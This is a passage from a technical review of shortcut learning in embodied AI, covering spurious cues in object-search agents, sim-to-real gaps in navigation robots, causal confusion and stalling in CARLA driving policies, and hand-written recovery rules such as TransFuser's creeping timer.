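With augmentation, the agent loses 9 points instead of 31 when its target's room changes colour. It scores 16 points higher in the repainted houses than the same design without augmentation, which recovers about half of the loss, but 6 points lower in houses with the training colours. The paper's summary compares relative drops of 69% without augmentation and 23% with it, which slightly overstates the benefit because the augmented agent starts from a lower score. The augmented agent also does no better in the repainted houses than the closed-world agent, which had no augmentation.

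Augmentation doesn't remove the bias either. In the room-naming test, it raised accuracy from 17% to 50%, but the classifier still labelled 77% of the green kitchens as bedrooms.

### Finding a cue that nobody planted

Language-based augmentation only works if someone already suspects the right feature. The three phrases named the three colours the team had planted, and the team tuned the strength for this bias. Hoftijzer and colleagues accept that ordinary domain randomisation could deal with wall colour in a simulator that is easy to edit. They hope language will help with subtler cues, such as pillows that always lie on beds, but they haven't tested this. Some cues may be hard to put into words, since image classifiers can rely on fine textures that people barely notice.

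Because the researchers planted the bias themselves, they know the right answer and can check both the diagnosis and the fix. The experiment shows that an agent can come to depend on colour even when furniture identifies the room just as reliably. It provides little evidence about how often ordinary simulators contain such cues, or how much harm they do. The link between colour and room was perfect, there were only 20 training houses, and the team had removed most other visual variety. An accidental correlation would usually be weaker and would compete with many others, so the fall from 68% to 30% is not an estimate of its effect.

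Some shortcuts arise without anyone designing them. *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model* (2025) describes agents trained to play the video game Pong that judge the ball's position from the height of the opponent's paddle. The cue works because the opponent normally follows the ball, but agents that depend on it do badly even in simplified versions of the game.

Software can now suggest some of a policy's possible weaknesses. In *From Failures to Learnable Worlds*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave a language model 15 successful and 15 failed episodes of an object-search policy in ProcTHOR, each described by measurements such as the number of rooms and the distance to walk before the target came into view. The model wrote short programs that combined these measurements into quantities that might reveal a weakness, such as the share of the route on which the target is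 out of sight. The system ran each program on a larger set of episodes and compared the policy's success in the third of episodes with the lowest values and the third with the highest. It kept a weakness only if the gap was large enough and the weakness added something to those it had already found.

The three agents in the study had different weaknesses. Further training in houses built around an agent's main weakness helped more than the same amount of training in random or merely difficult houses. However, this method could find a wall-colour shortcut only if wall colour were among the measurements. It also discards any feature that doesn't vary across the test episodes. In the houses with red kitchens and green bedrooms, every room had its usual colour, so the system could not have found the problem without some repainted houses.

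### Robots that ignore their instructions

Navigation policies that take written instructions can also learn shortcuts, because the scene alone often suggests where to go. *NavBind* (Sun, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tested four such policies at 3,252 forks in simulated routes. At each fork, a policy received two instructions that described the same route so far but then named different branches. Its position, camera view and history were the same for both, but the correct next four actions differed. Uni-NaVid had the highest reported success rate of the four on a standard benchmark, 56.1%, yet it produced the same actions for both instructions at 85.8% of the forks. StreamVLN, with a success rate of 54.4%, did so at 32.4%.

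An instruction could slightly shift the policy's action probabilities without changing its actions, so Sun and colleagues also checked whether each instruction made the actions for its own branch more probable. This held for both branches at 29% of forks for Uni-NaVid and 80% for StreamVLN, compared with about 25% expected by chance. Some of the spliced instructions may read unnaturally, and four actions are a short window, but the gap between the two policies is very large. The test doesn't identify which cue Uni-NaVid uses instead. However, changing an instruction is much easier than repainting a house, so a supervisor that could query the policy without moving the robot might run a version of this test during a real journey.

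One remedy is to break the link between scene and instruction in the training data. *CAST* (2025) does this for a ground robot by adding alternative instructions, and actions that would carry them out, to recorded drives. Its navigation data include 86,000 of these alternative action sequences.

Research on robot arms suggests why large datasets don't automatically solve the problem. Xing and colleagues found that in Open X-Embodiment, a collection of over a million robot recordings, scenes within each sub-dataset look much alike, while different sub-datasets barely overlap. When three policies trained on it were told in simulation to put a spoon on a towel, they consistently went to pick up a Coke can, a task from another sub-dataset. In a separate test on a real arm, a policy had learned to associate each task with a camera viewpoint. Adding recordings of a third object from both viewpoints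 raised its success on unfamiliar pairings of task and viewpoint from 20% to 75%. More variety can also make a policy worse. In simulation, increasing the number of viewpoints from two to ten, with each used for only one task, reduced a policy's success on new pairings to zero. Xing and colleagues acknowledge that they can't identify which accidental cues were used by policies trained on the full collection.

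Whether a policy takes a shortcut also depends on its network. Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026), in *When Listening Becomes Easier*, trained several policies on the same recordings with a planted viewpoint cue. One small policy, SmolVLA, never followed the cue, but a version with a different vision-language network often did. They also estimated each policy's reliance on the cue without running the robot, by checking whether its internal activity was more like the activity for the instructed task or for the task the viewpoint suggested. Across 21 combinations of policy and viewpoint gap, this measure had a rank correlation of 0.83 with how often the policy took the shortcut. But the comparison requires examples of both tasks and both viewpoints, so again someone must know which cue to look for.

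Their training remedy, task scrubbing, is less demanding. A second network is trained to predict the task from the policy's visual features, while those features are trained to make the prediction harder, so the instruction becomes the more reliable guide. Someone has to specify the tasks, but not the cue. The method wouldn't transfer directly to the coloured houses, because the wall colours there indicate which room the agent is in, not which object it has to find.

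## Policies that ranked best in simulation and worst in a real home

The most direct way to look for shortcuts when nobody has planted a misleading cue is to run the same policies in simulation and on a robot. *Navigating to Objects in the Real World* (Gervet, Chintala and colleagues, 2022) made this comparison for object search. Of four versions of one policy, the version that ranked best in simulation never succeeded in a real home, while the one that ranked worst in simulation did best there.

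### Three systems that search for objects

The robot was a Stretch, a light wheeled machine with a colour and depth camera. It had to find a chair, couch, potted plant, toilet, TV or bed in a home it had never seen, and stop within a metre of the object. It could move forward 25 centimetres, turn 30 degrees or stop. More than 20 collisions counted as a failure. A laser scanner tracked the robot's position and detected collisions, but the team did not use it for mapping, to match the simulated task.

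The modular system builds a semantic map, a floor plan in 5-centimetre squares that records obstacles, explored areas and the type of each object. An object detector trained on ordinary photographs labels what the camera sees, and depth readings are used to place each label on the map. Every 25 steps, a learned module uses the map and the name of the target to pick a point to explore. This module was trained by reinforcement learning in scanned homes, with a reward for getting closer to the target. A conventional planner then plans a path to the chosen point and updates it after every step. Once the target appears on the map, the planner directs the robot straight to it.

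In most of the systems described so far, a learned network drives the robot. Here the network is a high-level policy that only chooses subgoals for a hand-written planner.

The classical system uses the same map and planner but always explores the nearest unexplored area, whatever the target. The end-to-end system is a single network that turns colour images, depth, object labels and the robot's position into movements. Its design came from Habitat-Web, which at the time had the highest score on the 2022 Habitat competition benchmark. The end-to-end system learned by imitating 80,000 human demonstrations recorded in Habitat, and most versions then trained for 150 million steps with reinforcement learning.

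### Sixty runs in six homes

The team ran each system on the same 60 episodes in six real homes, which took 45 hours of robot time. The simulated scores come from 1,093 episodes in 20 scanned homes. The modular system's success rate rose from 81% in simulation to 90% in the real homes, and the classical system's rose from 78% to 80%. The end-to-end system's success rate fell from 77% to 23%.

That last comparison mixes results from two different policies. The team took one to all six homes, but it had scored 48% in simulation. The policy that scored 77% in simulation failed all ten of its attempts in one real home.

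The modular system's 81% includes 157 episodes in which the agent stopped at an object of the right type that nobody had labelled in the simulator. Without them, the figure is 67%. The paper describes this correction only for the modular system, so the three systems' performance in simulation may have differed more than their scores do.

The paper's list of individual runs includes 46 failures by the end-to-end policy. Of these, 18 involved more than 20 collisions and another 8 ran out of time. The remaining 20 ended early with fewer collisions, probably because the policy signalled arrival in the wrong place. Gervet and colleagues also saw the robot detect the target and then wander off, or keep returning to the same spots. The robot had only 200 steps per episode, compared with 500 in simulation, but this explains little of the drop in success rate. Even if all eight timed-out runs had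 succeeded, the rate would have been 37%.

### One home and its simulated copy

To find out where the loss came from, the team scanned one of the homes, loaded the scan into Habitat and ran the same ten episodes in the real home and in the simulated copy. They compared four variants of the end-to-end policy, changing one training choice at a time.

| Variant | Camera in training | Object detector trained on | Training method | Success, simulated benchmark | Success, simulated copy | Success, real home |
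|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Benchmark's | Simulated images | Imitation, then reinforcement | 77% | 80% | 0% |
| 2 | Robot's | Simulated images | Imitation, then reinforcement | 71% | 70% | 0% |
| 3 | Robot's | Photographs | Imitation, then reinforcement | 61% | 60% | 10% |
| 4 | Robot's | Photographs | Imitation only | 48% | 50% | 30% |

Every variant scored about the same in the simulated copy of the home as on the benchmark, so this home wasn't unusually hard. The drop in performance came from moving to the real building.

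The benchmark's camera has a 79-degree field of view and the robot's has a 42-degree one, so variant 1 saw much less on the robot than it had in training. Variant 2 trained with the narrower view, which made the simulated task slightly harder. Variant 3 replaced a detector tuned on Habitat's images with the modular system's detector, which worked worse on simulated images but better on real ones. Variant 4 skipped the reinforcement learning, which had added 13 points in simulation.

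The simulated ranking is based on more than a thousand episodes per variant, but the real one is based on ten. If variants 1 and 4 were equally good and three of their twenty real runs succeeded, variant 4 would get all three by luck about one time in ten. The evidence that reinforcement learning made the policy worse on the robot is even weaker, because the policy succeeded three times without it and once with it. But variant 1's fall from eight successes in the copy to none in the home is too large to be luck, and a team that chose by simulated score would have chosen variant 1.

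Similar success rates can also hide different failures. The modular system succeeded in eight of the ten episodes in the copy and nine in the home, but it failed different episodes in each. Gervet and colleagues measure this with the SRCC, computed across episodes instead of policies. For variants 1 and 2 this correlation is undefined, because a policy that always fails has no variation to correlate. Their reported values, 0.20 and 0.30, equal the share of episodes that ended the same way in both places. If the modular system's 0.70 is also such a share, three of its ten outcomes differed, with two episodes failing only in simulation and one only in the home.

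### Why the failures differed

Gervet and colleagues traced the modular system's failures in simulation by removing possible causes. When they gave it perfect object labels, 110 more episodes succeeded. Another 33 succeeded with 2,000 steps instead of 500, so the team counted these as exploration failures. They inspected the rest by hand and found 60 in which the agent had got stuck in a narrow passage of the simulator's navigation mesh. The other 157 involved unlabelled objects.

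| Cause of failure | Modular, simulation | Modular, real homes | Classical, real homes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object detector | 110 | 0 | 3 |
| Flawed navigation mesh | 60 | cannot occur | cannot occur |
| Exploration | 33 | 1 | 3 |
| Depth sensor | cannot occur | 5 | 6 |
| Total | 203 of 1,093 | 6 of 60 | 12 of 60 |

The modular system's failures in simulation and in the real home had few causes in common, partly because some causes could occur in only one setting. The simulator supplied perfect depth readings, and a real house has no navigation mesh. Detector errors could occur in both. At the rate seen in simulation, they would have ruined about six of the modular system's 60 runs on the robot, but they ruined none. The paper attributes the errors in simulation to imperfect scans that make some objects unrecognisable. However, the same detector also made errors in real homes, where they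 ruined three of the classical system's runs.

Depth errors corrupted the map in several ways. When the robot approached a door at an angle, noise could fill in the doorway on the map and make the room behind it seem unreachable. In one run, a mirror put a second bed on the map where there should have been a wall. In another, reflections from a TV screen kept the TV off the map.

A supervisor trained on the 203 simulated failures would predict failures near badly scanned objects and in narrow passages. Its training data would contain no example of a doorway that closes on the map as the robot approaches, and nothing to indicate that a depth reading can be wrong. To detect this failure, it would need a record that the doorway had been open, or another sensor to check the map against. The robot's laser scanner might have shown the open doorway, although mirrors can also cause errors in laser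 readings.

The modular design makes such checks possible because people can inspect its map and planned path. The end-to-end policy has no comparable intermediate output. Gervet and colleagues write that all they could do when transferring it was make its inputs in training and on the robot as similar as possible.

### Were the images to blame?

Gervet and colleagues blame the difference between simulated and real images. Their end-to-end policy acts on the images directly, whereas the modular system's exploration module receives only the map, which looks much the same in simulation and reality. The object detectors' accuracy, measured from 0 to 1, is direct evidence that the images differ. The detector trained on photographs scored 0.50 on real images and 0.35 on simulated ones, while the detector trained in simulation scored 0.45 on simulated images and 0.10 on real ones. A navigation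 policy acts on many images in a row, so its mistakes can accumulate.

This makes the image gap a very plausible cause, but the experiment doesn't isolate it, because the modular system also has an explicit memory of where it has been and a planner that steers around mapped obstacles. A clean test would give the end-to-end policy object labels without colour images, which Gervet and colleagues acknowledge they did not try.

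Depth noise is another possible cause. Training the end-to-end policy with Habitat's model of depth noise made it perform worse on the robot, which suggests that the noise model doesn't match the robot's camera. A third possible cause is inexact movement, because the policy trained with perfectly executed commands and a real robot rarely turns by exactly 30 degrees. The team left movement errors out of training because they understood Kadian and colleagues to have found that including them hurt performance on a robot, although those results were mixed. The 18 runs with more than 20 collisions could reflect poor vision, poor control or both.

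### Training with the robot's real motion

A later experiment shows that unrealistic motion alone can ruin an end-to-end policy. Janny, Poirier and colleagues at NAVER Labs Europe trained three point-goal agents and tested them on a wheeled robot in a real building (*Reasoning in visual navigation of end-to-end trained agents*, 2025). One agent used the usual four commands. The other two chose among 28 combinations of forward and turning speed, three times a second. In training, one of these two changed speed instantly, while the other followed a model of the robot's acceleration fitted to recorded drives.

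| Agent | Success in a simulated copy of the building, with realistic motion | Success on the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Four commands, no motion model in training | 10% | 0% |
| 28 speeds, no motion model in training | 25% | 10% |
| 28 speeds, motion model in training | 100% | 92.5% |

The last two agents differ only in the motion they trained with, so the motion model accounts for nearly all of the gain. Adding the motion model to the simulator also revealed the two bad policies before they reached the robot. A supervisor could learn about this weakness in simulation, but only in a simulator more realistic than the one the policy trained in.

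These results rule out the idea that end-to-end policies fail on robots simply because they are end-to-end, but the image gap could still have caused the earlier failures. Janny and colleagues estimated how much each input contributed to success and found that their agent relied mainly on wheel measurements and range scans, and much less on colour images. The agent was also given goal coordinates and didn't have to recognise objects.

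The 92.5% success rate depended partly on a hand-written rule. When the robot's sensors indicated that it was within 2 metres of the goal, the program erased the network's memory, which helped keep the robot from stopping too early. Without the rule, the robot succeeded 40% of the time. The rule needs an estimate of the distance to the goal, but it works without identifying what is wrong with the memory.

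In the same study, the agent also learned during training to estimate its future reward, and a supervisor might use this estimate as a signal. When people blocked a doorway in one demonstration, the estimate turned negative while the robot searched unsuccessfully for a way round, then rose sharply when the robot changed its route. This was a single episode, and an estimate learned in simulation could share the simulator's biases.

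### Training in a copy of the site

Another approach is to make the simulator resemble the building where the robot will work. In *EmbodiedSplat*, Chhablani, Ye and colleagues (2025) recorded rooms at a university with an iPhone for 20 to 30 minutes each. They made two surface meshes of each room. They converted one from a Gaussian splatting reconstruction, which represents a scene as a cloud of small coloured blobs, and took the other directly from the scanning app, Polycam. They loaded both into Habitat, trained existing image-goal policies there for another 20 million steps, and tested them on a Stretch robot in a real lounge, with ten runs per policy.

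| Policy's earlier training | Success in the real lounge, no extra training | After training in the splat mesh | After training in the Polycam mesh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scans of real homes | 50% | 70% | 70% |
| Synthetic homes | 10% | 40% | 50% |
| None | not tested | 10% | 50% |

The 40-point gain in the paper's summary therefore comes from the app's mesh, while the splat mesh produced a gain of 30 points. With ten runs each, the rise from 50% to 70% could easily be luck, but all four comparisons with the earlier policies show a gain.

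Even a near-perfect score in a copy of the exact room didn't show that a policy would work in the real one. The two policies with no earlier training trained for about 100 million steps in the copy alone and were nearly perfect there, but one succeeded in only one of ten real runs. Chhablani and colleagues attribute the difference between the two to visual detail, since the Polycam mesh uses the original photographs directly. Inexact movement can't easily explain the difference, because both policies drove the same robot in the same room, but the two meshes may also have differed in shape.

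The choice of reconstruction also affects which failures a supervisor would encounter. The supplement to *EmbodiedSplat* classifies 100 simulated episodes per mesh by outcome for the policy trained on real homes, before any extra training. In the Polycam copy of the lounge, 8 episodes timed out and 18 stopped early. In the splat copy, 19 timed out and 26 stopped early. A supervisor trained on the splat copy would therefore encounter more than twice as many time-outs from the same policy in the same room.

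*One Scan is Enough* (2026) converts a single scan of a building into training episodes for robots that follow written instructions. *Habitat-GS* (2026) makes Habitat's images more realistic by rendering them from Gaussian splats, but it still uses navigation meshes for movement and doesn't simulate collision forces.

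## Simulated cars that stay stopped, and a hand-written rule to restart them

A more realistic simulator does not remove shortcuts that come from the training recordings. Some simulated cars that learned to drive by imitation stop at a red light and never start moving again, even after it turns green. Most research on this failure uses CARLA, an open-source driving simulator with several towns, adjustable weather, and computer-controlled cars and pedestrians.

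### A brake light mistaken for a cause

In *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) describe two networks that learn to brake from the same recordings. The first gets images of the road and the dashboard, while the dashboard is hidden from the second. A light on the dashboard comes on whenever the driver brakes, so the first network can predict braking almost perfectly from the light. It then fails when it drives, because it brakes only when the light is on, and the light comes on only when the car brakes. The second network drives well despite having less information, because it has to react to pedestrians.

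This is causal confusion, because the cue accompanies the expert's action without causing it. Such cues are common in driving because a driver's action rarely changes from one moment to the next, so anything that shows what the driver did a moment ago, such as the brake light or the car's recent path, predicts well what the driver does now. The cue works equally well on validation recordings, since the expert is driving in those too. Once the network takes over, the cue shows only what the network itself did a moment ago.

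De Haan and colleagues support this with results that Wang and colleagues had obtained in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. Two networks learned to drive from overhead images, and one of them also received the car's recent path. That network predicted the expert's actions better on held-out recordings, with an error score of 0.834 compared with 0.989. But it drove 54% as far as the other and had more interventions (2.94 compared with 1.30) and more collisions (6.49 compared with 3.38). The collision figures vary widely, so their exact ratio means little, but the network that received the path did worse on all three driving measures.

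### Finding the causes by experiment

Recordings alone generally can't show which cues are causes, so de Haan and colleagues find out by letting the learner act. Their method has three steps:

1. Split each observation into separate factors. For video games, a second network compresses each frame into 30 or 50 numbers.
2. Train one network to cope with any selection of factors. At each training step, a random mask hides some factors, and the network also receives the mask.
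3. Run the network with different masks and record the total reward of each episode. A linear regression then estimates how much each factor helps or hurts, and the method tries promising masks more often. The final policy uses the mask with the highest predicted reward.

If X is the list of factors and G is the mask, a list of ones and zeros, then the policy for that mask is

$$\pi_G(X) = f(X \odot G,\; G)$$

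where ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry, so a zero hides the factor. Each mask stands for one hypothesis, or causal graph, about which factors cause the expert's actions. In the brake-light example, there are two factors and four masks. A car that uses only the light never starts to brake, while one that uses only the pedestrian does best, so the regression gives the pedestrian a high weight and the light a low one. The regression is necessary because the number of masks doubles with every factor, and 30 factors already allow more than a billion.

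The team added the previous action to the observation as a misleading cue, then tested the method on two simple control tasks and three Atari games. On the control tasks, it identified the true causes within tens of episodes. In two of the games, it matched a policy that had never seen the cue, and in the third it improved on the policy confused by the cue. A variant asks the expert what to do in situations where the masks disagree most. This helped on the control tasks but not in the games. The team did not try either version on driving, where testing a bad mask could cause a crash.

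These experiments succeed because the cue stops working as soon as the learner acts, whereas the wall colours in the earlier object-search experiment stay reliable in the training houses whatever the agent does. Causal confusion can't be seen in the recordings but appears when the policy drives in the simulator, so a supervisor that observes those drives has a good chance of encountering the failure.

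### Why a stopped car stays stopped

Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, found a natural case of causal confusion in CARLA. Their policy receives one camera image, the car's speed and a command such as "turn right at the next junction", and it outputs steering, throttle and brake. It learned from recordings of a program that drives with full access to the simulator's state. In those recordings, a stopped car nearly always stays stopped in the next moment, so the policy learns to associate low speed with not accelerating. The researchers call this the inertia problem.

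Some invented numbers show how a network can learn this even if it recognizes traffic lights quite well. Suppose the recordings contain two frames per second and the expert waits about 30 seconds at each red light. The car is then standing in 60 frames, and the light is red in the first 59 and green in the last, when the expert sets off. Suppose also that the network identifies the light's color correctly 95% of the time. For each stop, it correctly identifies green in 0.95 frames on average and mistakes red for green in 59 × 0.05 = 2.95. So when the car is standing and the network detects green, the light is actually green only 0.95 / 3.9, or 24%, of the time. Staying put is the better prediction, and always predicting it matches the expert in 59 frames out of 60. Codevilla and colleagues train their network on absolute error, which is minimized by predicting the median of the likely values.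 With a 24% chance of accelerating, the median throttle is zero.

This rule never starts the car. The expert drove off as soon as the light changed, so the recordings contain hardly any frames of a car standing at a green light. The stalled car stays stopped through repeated green lights. If the light is green half the time, a green reading is right 95% of the time for this car, but the network still uses the odds from the recordings, where a stopped car rarely faced a green light.

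The speed reading causes this problem because the network can use it to detect that the car is stopped. Suppose the recordings also contain, for every stop, 20 frames of the car driving through a green light. A network without the speed reading can't distinguish these frames from those of the stopped car, so it reads green correctly in 19.95 frames and wrongly in 2.95. A green reading then means "go" 87% of the time, and the car starts.

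Codevilla and colleagues counted episodes in which the car applied no throttle for at least the last 8 seconds before time ran out. Their share rose with the amount of training data, and the policies mostly did best with 10 hours of recordings rather than 50 or 100. More hours of driving mainly add more of the same behaviour. The standard remedies were already in place. *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning* (2021) points out that the recordings include deliberate steering noise and extra camera angles.

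The failure pattern also depends on chance. Codevilla and colleagues trained two policies with the same network design and data, changing only the random seed. One tended to hit other vehicles, while the other tended to stop for no reason and run out of time. A supervisor that had learned the first policy's failures would be badly prepared for the second's.

### Attempts to cure the network

Codevilla and colleagues tried to reduce the network's dependence on the speed reading by also training it to estimate the car's speed from the image. Driving and speed estimation share the part of the network that processes images. This encourages that part to pick up visual cues that go with speed and also indicate when to drive, such as a clear road or a green light. The table shows the share of episodes in which the car reached its goal in time without a serious collision.

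| Town and weather | Traffic | Without speed prediction | With speed prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seen in training | None | 92% | 97% |
| Seen in training | Regular | 72% | 83% |
| Seen in training | Dense | 28% | 42% |
| New | None | 66% | 90% |
| New | Regular | 54% | 56% |
| New | Dense | 13% | 24% |

Speed prediction helped in all six conditions, but these figures don't separate stalls from other failures, so part of the gain may have come from fewer crashes. The researchers still saw cars stall and say that speed prediction is not a final solution.

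A series of camera frames can reveal the car's last action just as a speed reading can. *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning* treats the inertia problem as a case of the "copycat problem", in which an imitator repeats the expert's previous action. However, results in *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction* (2022) suggest that history can help as well as harm. In regular traffic under training conditions, a policy that saw one frame averaged 53.0 collisions and 10.2 time-outs, while a policy that also saw earlier frames averaged 11.1 collisions and 21.9 time-outs. History roughly halved total failures but roughly doubled time-outs. The paper's own method reduced collisions further, to 6.8, but had 15.2 time-outs, still more than the single-frame policy.

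Samsami, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2021) warn in *Causal Imitative Model for Autonomous Driving* that reducing either inertia (staying stopped) or collisions can cause the other, because a car that accelerates more readily stays stopped less often but collides more often. They compress the scene into 128 numbers and keep only those whose past values help to predict the car's speed, a test known as Granger causality. A small network then sets the speed from the two numbers that remain. They report over 75% less inertia and over 30% fewer collisions than earlier methods. But the test identifies true causes only if the data include everything that influences the speed. A brake light could easily pass the test, because it comes on just before the car slows down.

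### A timer that restarts the car

TransFuser, a driving system by Chitta, Prakash and colleagues (2022), handles stalls with a hand-written rule called creeping. The system combines camera images with LiDAR, a laser scanner that measures distances. Its network predicts the car's next few positions, and a conventional controller turns them into steering, throttle and brake. The rule works as follows:

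- If the car has not moved for 55 seconds, the controller receives a target speed of 4 metres per second for 1.5 seconds. The team chose 55 seconds to exceed the expected wait at a red light.
- If the LiDAR detects anything in a small rectangle in front of the car, the program cancels the creep.

The program that supplied the recordings normally drives at 4 metres per second, so one creep covers at most 6 metres. The network then continues from a slightly different position, which may be enough to get it driving.

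CARLA's driving score for a route is the share of the route that the car completed, multiplied by a penalty factor for every infraction, such as 0.6 for hitting a vehicle and 0.7 for running a red light. A car that completes 80% of a route and commits each of these infractions once scores 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.7, or 33.6 out of 100. The infraction score is the product of the penalties alone. Chitta and colleagues tested the restart rule on 36 routes of about 1.5 kilometres each, in dense traffic.

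| Network receives speed | Creeping | Driving score | Route completed | Infraction score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Off | 46.35 | 78.28% | 0.63 |
| No | On | 56.68 | 92.28% | 0.62 |
| Yes | Off | 37.34 | 64.27% | 0.65 |
| Yes | On | 45.35 | 86.22% | 0.52 |

The 10-point gain in driving score without the speed reading may overstate the benefit of creeping, because the second row is the best of three training runs. The worst run scored 49.49, only 3 points more than the car without creeping. But even that run completed 90.67% of the route, so creeping does keep cars moving.

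The speed reading isn't the only cause of stalling. The network without it did better, as in the invented example, but still needed the rule. Chitta and colleagues suggest that an imbalance in the training data may be an important factor. The network may also be able to tell from a single image that the car is stopped, for instance from the bumper of the car in front.

The rule works without settling this question because it detects one failure pattern and responds in the same way whatever the cause, like the routines for freeing agents stuck against walls. It needs only the car's movement, a clock and a distance sensor, but the person writing it must know how long traffic lights stay red.

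### What the timer costs and misses

The most obvious drawback is lost time. At its normal speed, the car could drive 220 metres, about a seventh of a typical test route, in the 55 seconds before the rule acts.

Creeping may also lead to more infractions. The infraction score drops from 0.65 to 0.52 between the last two rows of the table. Most of this drop is probably due to the car driving farther, since penalties multiply along the way. At a constant rate of infractions per kilometre, the extra distance alone would lower the score to about 0.56.

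LiDAR can't detect the colour of a traffic light, so the rule would send the car forward at an empty junction where the light stays red for more than 55 seconds. The safety check covers only a small rectangle in front of the car, so it would miss a vehicle approaching quickly from the side. The rule also fails to resolve some stalls. If a parked car is just ahead, the safety check cancels every creep, even if there is room to drive around it. A car that keeps edging forward and braking never triggers the timer.

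Chitta and colleagues also tried applying the safety check all the time. On the 36 routes they had used to tune the rectangle's size, this raised TransFuser's driving score from 42.51 to 49.49. On CARLA's official test, which uses secret routes, the score fell from 50.57 to 41.93. The car lost less of its score to infractions, but it completed only 59% of the route instead of 74%. A hand-written supervisor can therefore overfit to familiar roads, much as a learned policy can.

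The driving score is a poor guide for training a supervisor to handle stalls, because on long routes it can fall when a car drives further. *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets* (Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues, 2024) corrected this flaw with a new version of the score. Suppose a car hits one vehicle per kilometre on a route of 12.4 kilometres, the average length of CARLA's newer validation routes, and each collision multiplies its score by 0.6. If the car stalls after 2 kilometres, it scores 100 × (2 / 12.4) × 0.6², or 5.8. If it finishes the route, it scores 100 × 0.6^12.4, or about 0.2, so a supervisor trained to maximise the original score would learn to leave it stalled.

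### Steering towards the next point on the route

TransFuser rarely leaves its route, which is surprising for a policy trained only on recordings, because small steering errors should accumulate. Jaeger, Chitta and Geiger (2023), in *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models*, traced this ability to another shortcut. CARLA gives the car its route as a series of target points in the centre of the lane, about 30 metres apart. The expert always drives through these points, so the network learns to steer towards the nearest one. Reaching each point returns the car to the centre of the lane, which removes its accumulated error.

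To test this, the team trained one version of TransFuser with target points and another with simple commands such as "turn right". The version with target points completed 84% of its route, compared with 56% for the other. It never strayed far from the route, while the other did so 0.86 times per kilometre. The team also forced cars out of their lane. The networks then predicted paths towards the nearest target point, even though they had not been trained for such positions.

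The shortcut fails when the next target point is far away, for example beyond a bend. The predicted path may then cut the corner and cross into the oncoming lane. Jaeger and colleagues observed this in TransFuser and in TCP, another driving system, at night in a town neither had trained in.

TransFuser also predicts a map of the road around the car. In the example the researchers show, the map was quite accurate, but the path did not follow it. They suspect the cause is the step that averages the network's image features over the whole scene, because averaging discards information about where things are. Replacing that step with a component that keeps positions raised route completion from 84% to 93% and cut collisions with fixed objects from 1.04 to 0.55 per kilometre. Adding training images from shifted and rotated cameras cut these collisions to 0.10 per kilometre. Together, the two changes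 greatly reduce the harm, but the model still uses target points and so depends on an accurate map.

As with sliding, removing the shortcut would make the policy worse, because the same behaviour that makes cars cut corners also brings a drifting car back into its lane. A supervisor would need to tell these situations apart, and the network's own outputs might be enough for that. The supervisor could reject any predicted path that leaves the correct lane on the predicted road map. The route planner is already a supervisor that issues subgoals, so another option might be for it to place a target point just before each bend.

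### Newer shortcuts in CARLA

*PlanT 2.0*, by Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2025), shows that causal confusion was still a problem six years after the first studies, though it doesn't revisit target points. Its planner receives an exact list of nearby objects from the simulator instead of camera images, so the researchers can move one car or turn the planner's own vehicle without changing anything else. They left the vehicle's speed out of the inputs because adding it made driving worse overall in early tests.

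Leaving it out also causes a problem. When the researchers raised the speed limit in a scene with a pedestrian crossing the road, the planner chose a stopping point closer to the pedestrian. They infer that the planner uses the speed limit to guess how fast the vehicle is going, so it may brake too little when the vehicle is already moving slowly.

The planner also uses its vehicle's heading as a cue. To pass an obstacle, the expert turns into the other lane only when that lane is free, so in the recordings a turned vehicle always has a clear road. Gerstenecker and colleagues rotated the vehicle in four scenes with oncoming traffic. At about 10 to 15 degrees, the predicted speed jumped to normal driving speed, although the traffic had not changed. This is the same mistake as with the brake lights, because the heading results from the decision to overtake.

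In another scene, a car restarts when it should wait for a parked vehicle to pull out in front of it. The planner has learned to slow down before the vehicle moves. But CARLA uses the approaching car's speed to decide when the vehicle pulls out, so if the car slows down too early, the vehicle is still parked when the car is less than 6 metres away. This never happened in training, and the planner predicts a speed of 36 kilometres per hour and causes a collision, which a timer for stationary cars can't prevent.

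Gerstenecker and colleagues recommend more varied recordings, which might prevent several of these mistakes. Simple rebalancing, such as giving more weight to rare actions, may not be enough. Zimmerlin and colleagues advise against weighting frames by how common their type is, and instead look for frames where the correct output changes. At a traffic light, that would pick out the moment the expert sets off.

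A supervisor could check for the heading shortcut by running the planner a second time with the vehicle's heading set straight ahead. If the predicted speed drops sharply while the traffic stays the same, the planner is relying on the heading. The supervisor can do this without moving the vehicle or knowing the training data, but someone must already suspect that the heading is the problem. The check is also much harder with a camera-based policy, because the supervisor would have to generate a realistic image of the same road from another angle.

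## A navigation policy trained on top of a simulated walking controller

Engineers wrote the restart timer for stalled cars after seeing the failure. A high-level policy can instead learn by trial and error which tasks the lower-level policy does badly, and choose others. But if it trains in a simulator, it learns the simulated robot's weaknesses, which may differ from the real robot's.

### Learning to take a detour

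Suppose a high-level policy can send a robot to its goal along a 10-metre route through a cluttered room or an 18-metre detour along a corridor. The low-level policy completes the short route 60% of the time and the detour 98% of the time. Every metre costs 1 point and a failure costs another 50. If a failed run also pays for the whole route, then

$$\text{expected cost} = \text{length} + 50 \times (1 - \text{success rate})$$

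The penalty is 10 + 50 × 0.4 = 30 points for the short route and 18 + 50 × 0.02 = 19 points for the detour, so training favours the detour. To learn this, the high-level policy only needs enough experience of both routes and an observation that distinguishes them.

The short route becomes the better choice once its success rate exceeds 82%, so a simulator that gets this rate wrong can reverse the decision. If the simulated robot completed the short route 95% of the time, the expected cost would be only 12.5 and the policy would learn to take it. On the real robot, the expected cost of that route would still be 30. The opposite error adds less to the expected cost but is harder to notice. If the simulated robot struggles in the cluttered room but the real one would succeed there 95% of the time, the policy takes a detour with an expected cost of 19 instead of the short route at 12.5. The robot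 still nearly always arrives, so its success rate doesn't reveal the problem.

### Penalties for subgoals the low level misses

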